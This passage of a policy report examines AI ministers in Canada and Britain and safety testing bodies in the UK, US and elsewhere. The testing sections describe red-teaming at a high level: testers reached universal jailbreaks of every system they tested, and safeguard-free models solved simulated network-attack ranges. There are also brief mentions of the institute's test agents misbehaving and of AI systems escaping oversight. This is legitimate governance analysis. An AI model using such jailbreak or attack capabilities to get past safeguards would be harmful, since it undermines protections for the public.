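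Canada's earlier attempt at an AI law, Bill C-27, would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems, but it lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Hatfield asked for a thorough public consultation if Solomon tried again. In July 2026, fourteen months into the job, Solomon was still preparing rules for private companies' use of AI and data privacy standards, according to Kantipur. His priorities included Canadian data centres and keeping AI researchers in the country.

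The rules closest to the new minister's job were therefore still drafts after more than a year. Canada might also act on AI through criminal law and consumer protection, but other ministers are responsible for the first and much of the second. Adegboyega Ojo, who holds a research chair in AI governance at Carleton University, anticipated this problem in Global Finance's *Canada*, arguing that the minister might have to coordinate more broadly across departments and provinces. Solomon has the industry department's support, but this doesn't give him authority over other departments or the provinces.

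Solomon talked more about safety in the autumn of 2026. In September he discussed a new international AI safety organisation with his counterparts (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026), following Carney's conversations with other leaders (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*, 2026). By November, Solomon was calling Canadians' safety the government's "number one priority" (Jäger, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*, 2026). An international body could eventually matter more than a Canadian statute, because most of the leading developers are abroad, but talks about founding one don't bind any company.

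### Narayan's job in Britain

*The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, an official British government profile, divides Narayan's responsibilities between two departments. In the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, they include AI policy, data infrastructure, semiconductors, economy-wide adoption and AI Growth Zones (areas the government has chosen for data centres). In the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, they are AI strategy, the new AI Taskforce, public sector adoption, an institute for AI economics and the AI Security Institute.

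Only one of the fourteen items on the two lists, the AI Security Institute, is plainly about safety, although AI policy and strategy could also cover safety. According to *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*, the government's page for the old post, Narayan had six responsibilities as a junior minister before July, and two of them, the institute and online safety, were about protecting people. The promotion mainly added work on growth and adoption, though counting items is a crude measure because a minister could spend half the week on one of them.

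Narayan is also less powerful than "cabinet-level" suggests. He attends cabinet but is not a full member, and he lacks a secretary of state's control over spending, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*. More senior ministers in both of his departments have the final say on money and priorities. Before July, responsibility for AI belonged to the secretary of state for science and technology, a full cabinet member who ran a specialist department and covered the rest of technology too. Narayan is more junior and speaks only for AI. Tom Skinner, a former government adviser, suggested that he might be more of a "first mate" than a captain.

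He also leads the AI Taskforce, whose remit is to transform public services and unlock growth, according to *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). That announcement gave no budget or staff numbers. It named the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce as an example to follow, which is slightly worrying. The earlier unit had a goal that anyone could check by counting doses. A government can count AI adoption in much the same way, so the multitask model predicts that the new unit will favour adoption over safety.

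The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. Its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. This could help safety, because Vallance can take bad news to the prime minister even if Narayan would prefer to wait. It could also leave officials unsure whose instructions to follow. Dods warns of overlapping centres of influence unless the government settles who controls the taskforce's budget, staff and decisions.

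### The break-up of the technology department

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023. Burnham abolished it in July 2026 and divided its work among three departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), justified this by describing technology and innovation as the foundation of the whole economy and "not separate sectors".

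| Part of DSIT's work | New department |
| --- | --- |
| AI strategy, public sector AI adoption, the AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office |
| Science and innovation, research funding, the Sovereign AI Unit | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Government Digital Service, telecoms, online safety | Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |

On 21 July, a day after Narayan's appointment, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked in the House of Lords what the change would mean for the institute and three other bodies, according to Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026). Lionel Tarassenko, a peer who belongs to no party, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, which he equated with three generations of frontier models. He wanted assurances that the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit could keep their momentum, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI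 plans* reports.

A year is a long time at the current pace. Narayan's September statement cites the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete has doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the tasks become about five times longer in a year, and Narayan added that most recent models had beaten the trend. Ruth Anderson replied for the government that AI would now have a dedicated minister attending cabinet, and that the institute would move to the prime minister's office. These changes showed that the government took AI seriously, but Tarassenko was worried about lost time.

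The move also costs money. *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop's article for the Institute for Government think tank, says that reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included. Departments have to buy new IT systems and bring civil servants' salaries into line. The figure is for reorganisations in general, not this one. Dunlop's more specific complaint is that DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation and from absorbing the Government Digital Service. That service includes the government's AI incubator, and neither of Narayan's departments now runs it.

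The breakup of DSIT quickly caused some disruption. In early August, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to three secretaries of state because ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) quotes her concern for "the thousands of civil servants affected". According to Penketh, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, a government-backed consortium to make AI auditing a recognised profession launched in the week of the reshuffle without knowing which department it would belong to.

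The break-up seems to have disrupted testing less than policy work. Afterwards the AI Security Institute tightened the security of its own test environments, and by October it was evaluating the latest generation of models. A likely reason is that the institute moved as a single unit, while the government split the policy teams around it. Tarassenko's guess of 12 months probably fits policy better than testing, but fewer than five months have passed.

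### Safety where growth policy is made

The best argument for an AI minister is that governments mostly decide how much AI risk to accept while deciding something else, such as where to allow data centres or which model the health service should buy. A safety body outside those discussions may hear about a decision only after it is made. A minister responsible for both growth and safety also has much more to bargain with than one responsible only for safety, and could offer a developer cheap electricity or a government contract in return for early access to its models.

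Narayan made a version of this argument in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech on 12 October. He said the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe, and that this was why the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table. In July he had given a broader reason, which was to "reindustrialise with AI, secure our country, and support our public services". In between, reports of misbehaving AI agents had multiplied and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had publicly resigned over safety. A minister's priorities can change quickly when the public is worried, which is an advantage over a slower institution, but those priorities can also change back.

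Some of what the government has done since July helps safety. It has committed £115 million to AI biosecurity and to a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Two pilots have used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. However, the £115 million comes from the Defence Investment Plan, so it is hard to attribute to Narayan's seat. Fixing government systems protects the public but doesn't change how developers build their models.

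Narayan's September statement also shows how a minister can provide accountability. He told Parliament that his own institute was one of the organisations involved and that it had stopped the relevant work. The institute had already published its account in July, so the statement revealed little new, but MPs knew whom to question about it.

Legislation is a harder test, because a voice in cabinet ought to matter most there. On 16 July, days before the change of government, a minister answering a Lords question about AI legislation pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, asked about AI regulation in September, and Narayan replied in a letter of 23 September 2026 that the full range of possible interventions was under consideration.

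At the Labour Party conference soon afterwards, Narayan said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasons, which were that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

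The first reason is even weaker, because Narayan's job includes data infrastructure and AI Growth Zones. He is therefore responsible for ending the shortage of data centres that supposedly keeps Britain safe. Neither reason applies to a model trained in California and sold in London. The case illustrates the problem with one person holding both briefs, since a minister who also wants growth has a motive to find the existing law sufficient.

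Two weeks later Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which predates his promotion, to cover AI systems that escape human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses. It had not yet decided on any of these changes.

In his October speech Narayan compared the present to the industrial revolution. Early laws to protect children in mills achieved little, he said, because the state couldn't enforce them, and in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors. The AI Security Institute has far more expertise than that inspectorate did, with more than a hundred technical experts. But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, while the institute can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Giving it a similar right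 would take an act of Parliament, and a minister in cabinet is supposed to help get such acts onto the government's legislative programme.

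## Safety institutes: testing models inside government

Britain's AI Security Institute has no power over developers, so it can only find problems and report them. It studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, which is enough of a record to examine whether reporting problems works.

### Staff, pay and money

Rishi Sunak's government started the UK's AI Security Institute in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million. By May 2024 its technical team had more than 30 researchers, according to its *Fourth progress report*. It now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the institute put its funding at £66 million a year. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026), though the companies it tests spend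 billions.

Normal civil service pay would make it hard to hire these people, so the institute adds an allowance for technical skill. Its job adverts have offered technical staff between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year. That is a lot for a civil servant, but leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government anyway.

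The work itself is probably part of what attracts people to the institute. A tester there may see several companies' unreleased models in a year and can compare them, whereas a researcher at OpenAI sees OpenAI's. This fits Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole's suggestion that a sense of profession can motivate officials whose results the public rarely sees.

The AI Security Institute says it designed itself like a start-up, but legally it is a directorate, or division, of a government department. It has put more than £15 million into research grants. The technology secretary at the time, Kyle (2025), instructed it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, including "open" models that anyone can download.

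### How a voluntary test works

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. The agreement is not legally binding, so companies choose whether to take part in each test. A company that does normally gives the testers remote access to the model, and may also supply a version with the safeguards switched off.

Testers need versions of the model with and without its safeguards. They use the version without safeguards to learn what the model can do, such as carry out a cyber-attack or help someone with dangerous biology. They try to get past the safeguards on the other version to learn how much skill and time a criminal would need to do the same. Neither result is much use alone, because a very capable model with strong safeguards could be safer to release than a weaker model with none.

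The testing combines large sets of automated tasks with attempts by human experts to break the safeguards. The institute can also call on people whom a company can't easily hire. Kyle's letter lists the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which helps the institute judge whether a model's scientific abilities have military uses, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). This gives companies a reason to cooperate. Some knowledge about chemical weapons is secret, so a developer may need a government to check whether its model has learned something dangerous about them.

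Afterwards the institute tells the developer what it found, informs ministers and other officials, and publishes some of the results. Narayan has described the aim as working with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used", Computer Weekly reports. That requires developers to share models early enough to leave time for repairs. If a company shares a model ten days before launch and the testers find a serious flaw on the eighth day, under a voluntary arrangement the company alone decides whether to try to repair it in two days, postpone the launch or go ahead anyway.

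The institute's access to models was inconsistent from the start. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee raised reports in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite the companies' agreement at Bletchley.

### The Zero Energy results

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives results from the institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, the range the institute was using in April, and its builders did not plant a way in.

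| Published | Model | Range | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | The second model to solve it |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never solved |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved in all 12 runs |

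The AI Security Institute estimated that The Last Ones would take people about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 solved it only with no active defences in place, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs reported in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, and the median run cost $168. Twelve runs is a small sample, but if the model's true success rate were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. Three successes in ten runs is a much less precise result, and would fit a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

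Conditions on Zero Energy favoured the attacker. Nobody was defending the network, the models' cyber safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute disclosed all this and warned that the results do not apply to the models as the public uses them, with safeguards on.

This is strong evidence of technical capacity. Within eight months of reporting the first success on a small, weakly defended network, the institute had built a much harder one in consultation with the NCSC. It had obtained two leading models without their safeguards, and its new test clearly separated them from GPT-5.6 Sol. Few governments could do that. But a test that a model passes every time can't measure how much better the next model is, so the institute has to keep building harder ones.

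### What testing changed

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the technology department's annual accounts, say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. That count doesn't cover how the developers responded, and the best public evidence on that comes from the developers themselves.

In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said the same month that British and American government testers had found a general way past its safeguards, and that it had restructured them in response. In both cases a company fixed flaws that government testers had found, which is strong evidence that such testing can improve safeguards. But the companies had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works,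 and because they chose what to disclose, outsiders can't tell how many reports led to no changes.

Safeguards have been getting harder to break. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* summarizes the institute's review of its first two years of tests. The time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute probably deserves some credit for the improvement, but companies also employ their own testers and have their own reasons to prevent misuse.

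GPT-6 Astra shows why credit is hard to assign. Before releasing it, OpenAI announced that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework, and that it had therefore scaled up testing of its safeguards. The institute's December results support that rating. They are a useful second opinion from a body that isn't selling the model, but OpenAI had already acted on its own evidence.

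A government can fix flaws more directly in software it owns, because it doesn't need a developer's permission. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre, describes weekly sessions in which officials used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws. The sessions, which had help from the institute's specialists, aimed to mitigate the flaws as well as find them.

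The institute has also affected what ministers say. On 29 November 2026 its directors wrote to the prime minister that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they "remain highly uncertain". In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) also called current safety methods significantly limited and saw no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

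Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and published it. He then proposed four principles for international talks. Two would have developers report incidents rapidly and let independent experts check their work, possibly from inside the labs. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham credits conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as the institute, so the letter was only one cause. The principles do not bind any developer yet.

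### The Lords exchange of June 2026

On 16 June 2026 a member of the House of Lords criticised voluntary testing and asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models. Westminster Brief reproduces the exchange. The institute had tested two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before their launch. Another peer described Fable as Mythos with added safeguards. According to the first peer, the institute had found ways round the safeguards, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and Anthropic had gone ahead anyway.

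The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models, but neither confirmed nor disputed the claim about weaknesses. The minister said that the government had worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators, and that many basic precautions would make such models less effective as weapons. On legislation, the minister replied that sectoral regulators were best placed to know the risks in their own fields. This didn't really answer the question, because the peer had asked who could stop the launch of a general-purpose model, and a regulator of banks or medicines can't do that.

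The accusation against Anthropic is less damning than it sounds. If the institute can get past the safeguards of every model it tests, every company that releases a model after such a test releases it with weaknesses. How serious the weaknesses were and whether Anthropic fixed any of them before launch matter much more, but the exchange did not settle either point. Nobody disputed that the decision to launch was the company's.

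By then the US government had forced both models off the market. One peer complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not a US citizen. Another understood that American officials had used the legislation available to them because of security flaws. The minister said the models were unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. The clearest interruption to a frontier model in this period came from a government using legal powers, and no one in the exchange linked it to the British tests.

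### Losing access in September 2026

Three months later the institute lost early access to new models. Stan reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share them with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official's reason was that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. On 22 September the two companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test these either.

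The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That is a short time for a government, but the companies released three models on a single day either during the interruption or just before it.

Both companies had shared earlier models voluntarily, so the obstacle this time was a foreign government. A British law could help by making early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But it might also leave an American company with contradictory orders from two governments, and the company might then launch later in Britain or not at all.

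In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommended changes to close ten gaps in British AI law, including the lack of a legal right to models and of any power to halt their deployment. The committee, made up of MPs from three parties, called the institute's work "invaluable" but concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Ministers had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing when its name still included "Safety", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. That statute would have strengthened the institute's "voluntary collaboration role", so it might not have included a right to demand models.

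### Independence from companies and ministers

The institute recruits from the companies it tests, and its staff can go back to them, which raises the usual worry about revolving doors. But testers who hope for a job at an AI company can impress it by breaking its safeguards, so ambition may make them search for flaws more thoroughly. Ambition is more likely to cause trouble when staff have to make a judgement that costs a company money, such as advising ministers that a model isn't ready.

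Advisers close to ministers also move to AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a role at Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her complaint was about ARIA's money and confidential information, and it is not evidence that anyone softened a test at the institute.

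Research partnerships also tie institutes to the companies they test. The AI Security Institute has expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement, so the company is both its partner and a subject of its tests. Joint research teaches the testers how the models work, but it would make a harsh public report about the company awkward.

Ministers have more direct control over the institute, and the best example is its change of name in February 2025. Kyle said "Security" better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other work in his department. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

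The new name marked a retreat on bias, though many people took it as a retreat from safety in general. Kyle's letter still covered the possibility that models themselves could become dangerous, and the directors' warning to Burnham in November 2026 was largely about that. The institute also published an embarrassing account of its own test agents' misbehaviour in July. A body that had learned to avoid unwelcome findings would probably have done neither. Closer work with security agencies may still make the institute more secretive over time, because those agencies publish less of their work.

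Parliament has had some trouble getting access to the institute. In July 2026 the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute's staff for an inquiry into AI and work. The institute did not confirm the request for almost two months, then offered a date during a recess, when MPs would be away. The committee's chair complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that public institutions should not work with Parliament in this way (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

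The delay coincided with the break-up of the institute's department, which is a plausible innocent explanation for it. The institute appeared before the committee on 13 October, on the last panel of a session on AI safety, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The complaint is therefore weak evidence that the institute was avoiding scrutiny, but it does suggest that MPs had few ways to press the institute beyond a stern letter copied to the minister.

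Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help build a British industry of firms that check AI systems, so that it depends less on early access. The government has estimated that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Their plan would give the institute the goal of promoting an industry for the first time, though the goal is fairly mild because the institute would promote the checkers, not the developers. This goal would be riskier if the institute also had to judge the quality of those firms' work, but they would leave certification to the national accreditation service, which avoids most of that problem.

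### Institutes in six other countries

Britain has often helped other governments set up similar bodies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that now have one. Most started with far less money than Britain's. Canada's institute began in 2024 with C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the British institute's annual funding.

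| Country | Where the institute sits | Early resources | Function and published work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | A public agency for information technology | A few dozen staff | Guides for companies on evaluating AI and attacking their own systems to find flaws |
| Singapore | A university research centre | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 | Testing research, including joint reports on how models behave in different languages |
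| South Korea | A state research institute for electronics | A plan for about 30 staff | Evaluation and research with Korean companies and universities |
| Canada | The federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | Mostly research, much of it through grants to academics |
| India | A network of universities and other partners | A share of the national AI programme | Research projects on subjects such as bias and detecting deepfakes |
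| Australia | The federal industry department | A$29.9 million | Monitoring and testing of AI, and advice to regulators |

It would make little sense for all six to copy Britain, because none of them is home to the leading American developers and a company preparing a launch won't want seven governments running the same tests. A small institute can do more by studying something the larger ones miss. Singapore's work on languages is a good example, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay without a tester in London noticing.

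Japan's guides are aimed at the many companies that build products on someone else's model, most of whom the British institute's tests don't reach. The guides' effect is harder to observe than that of the tests, because a company can follow a guide without telling anyone.

South Korea's institute, unlike Britain's, has a basis in statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Canada's and Australia's institutes sit in departments whose main job is to help industry grow, an arrangement that caused trouble at NISA in Japan. The danger is smaller for a body that mostly funds or does research than for one that must order companies to spend money on safety.

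### The international network

In November 2024, safety institutes and similar bodies from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed an international network. India was not among them. The European Union takes part through its AI Office, which also enforces a law.

The network's most useful work is on testing methods. For its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on a Meta model that anyone could download, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A government reading a foreign test report therefore needs to know whether a low score reflects a safer model or just a different way of asking the questions. A later exercise covered ten languages, and a third covered AI agents.

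The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and several other national institutes now use it, including the American one. This lets a small institute repeat a British test without first spending a year building its own tools.

In December 2025 the network's members dropped "safety institutes" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the technical work more accurately, which was the official reason for the change. Politics probably mattered too, because the Trump administration disliked the word "safety", the American and British bodies had both removed it from their own names earlier that year, and dropping it made it easier for the United States to stay in the network.

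The network gives its members no power over developers or each other. In September 2026, while Britain was coordinating the network, the White House asked American companies to withhold their new models from British testers, although the US government's own testing centre is also a member.

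## The US testing centre and its chain of command

A president founded the American member of that network without an act of Congress. A commerce secretary rewrote its duties, and another president's order renamed it. In 2026 it lost two directors, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations and told some of its staff to answer to the White House. Parts of this account come from anonymous officials rather than the public record.

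### Three names

The Biden administration set up the centre within NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its legal basis was an executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and a later president can withdraw it. In 2024 the institute formed testing partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic.

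In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It stayed in NIST and kept testing models. Its mandate now also covers foreign AI, including searching rival countries' systems for hidden "backdoors". NIST says the mandate includes opposing foreign regulation of American technology and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

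Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Tech Policy Press' *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators* described an even greater focus on national security and American competitiveness. According to MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name. Carson was right about the testing, which continued much as before.

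The centre's duty to oppose foreign regulation could still affect what it publishes. If its staff found that an American model gave dangerous help with biology, a published report would warn the public. It would also give a European regulator a strong reason to restrict the model, and the centre is supposed to guard against such restrictions. Reports on Chinese models don't create this conflict, and the evaluations of named models that NIST lists from mid-2025 onwards all appear to be of Chinese ones. This pattern doesn't prove that the mandate affects what is published, because American developers' wish for confidentiality could also produce it.

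The third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, came with Trump's September 2026 order on terminology and matters less.

### Agreements, tests and money

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced new voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms, so the centre now had agreements with five developers.

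The agreements let staff test models before and after release, and companies often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none. Staff can also work in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a lot for a small office, but it doesn't show what effect the evaluations had. Outsiders have seen few of the results and know little about what developers did with them.

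The evidence on developers is mixed. Anthropic credited both American and British testers when it restructured its safeguards in 2025. But the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable in 2026 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre may have reported flaws privately, especially after classified tests, so the lack of published findings is only weak evidence that it found none.

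Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer puts the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million because it adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. This difference explains why some reports put the British institute's funding at eight times the centre's and others at almost six times.

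The centre still employs some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. A single test can be cheap (the British institute's runs cost $168 each), so the small budget probably limits how many test designers the centre can employ more than how many tests they can run.

The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations of AI during purchasing. This could give companies that want government customers a reason to fix the problems the centre finds. Otherwise, neither developers nor other officials have to act on its work.

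The centre's lack of authority showed in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to take Mythos and Fable off the market. The centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. According to Transformer, the evaluations nevertheless had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If that is accurate, the centre had the expertise and the information, but few of the decision-makers listened to it, even though it was part of the department that formally made the decision.

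### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, then removed him after four days. Chris Fall soon replaced him as director. Several news organisations have reported the removal, but the motive is less certain. Transformer mentions the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic as part of the explanation, without naming a source.

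That explanation is plausible, because the administration and Anthropic were in an open dispute. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts. One could also reasonably object to a former Anthropic employee judging the models of Anthropic and its competitors, but that doesn't explain why the administration changed its mind within a week, since it presumably knew where Burns had worked when it hired him.

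Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. NIST's public list of the centre's releases is consistent with this. It includes an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro from 1 May and another evaluation from July, with nothing about the agreements in between. The agreements probably survived, since two people familiar with the centre said in July that it was still testing frontier models.

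Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*), and a department official said the appointment had always been temporary. But Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, cited public reporting in a letter that the White House had abruptly ousted both Fall and Burns (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Neither account has much evidence behind it. An ousting would fit the pattern set in April, but Khanna gave no details, and the department had an obvious interest in making the departure look planned.

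Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The post was still empty in early November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. An acting head who also runs NIST has less time to defend a small unit in arguments with White House officials, so the vacancy may have harmed the centre more than either departure did.

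### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. Gizmodo's summary of the story names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The pause was to last while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, then a week old, which directed the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities.

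The reported reason was national security, particularly the concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the order, telling the newspaper that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Some officials reportedly thought the executive order was giving a new group work that the centre already did.

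A letter from a senator in the president's own party is the clearest public sign that politicians believed the report. In the letter, dated 26 June, the Republican Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

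Three weeks later the centre was publishing evaluations again. All three evaluations it released that summer and autumn were of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Main finding on cyber ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 July | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | About level with Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released in February |
| 23 July | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models |
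| 17 September | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | The most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks |

American and British testers produced the Kimi K3 assessment together within a week of the model's release. They published it four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for making the model available for download, so defenders had some warning. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

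On a separate benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never built an attack that let it run arbitrary code on the target. The leading American models did so on about 20 of the 41. But Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers called the work preliminary and based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability on this one benchmark.

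The centre published this six weeks after officials told it to stop. The most likely explanation is that the order was a pause, as the original report described it, and that it either ended by mid-July or never covered Chinese models. The British institute's involvement can't fully explain the publication, because the GLM-5.2 report appeared six days earlier without a British partner. The centre finished that assessment on 8 July and released it nine days later, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so any delay was short.

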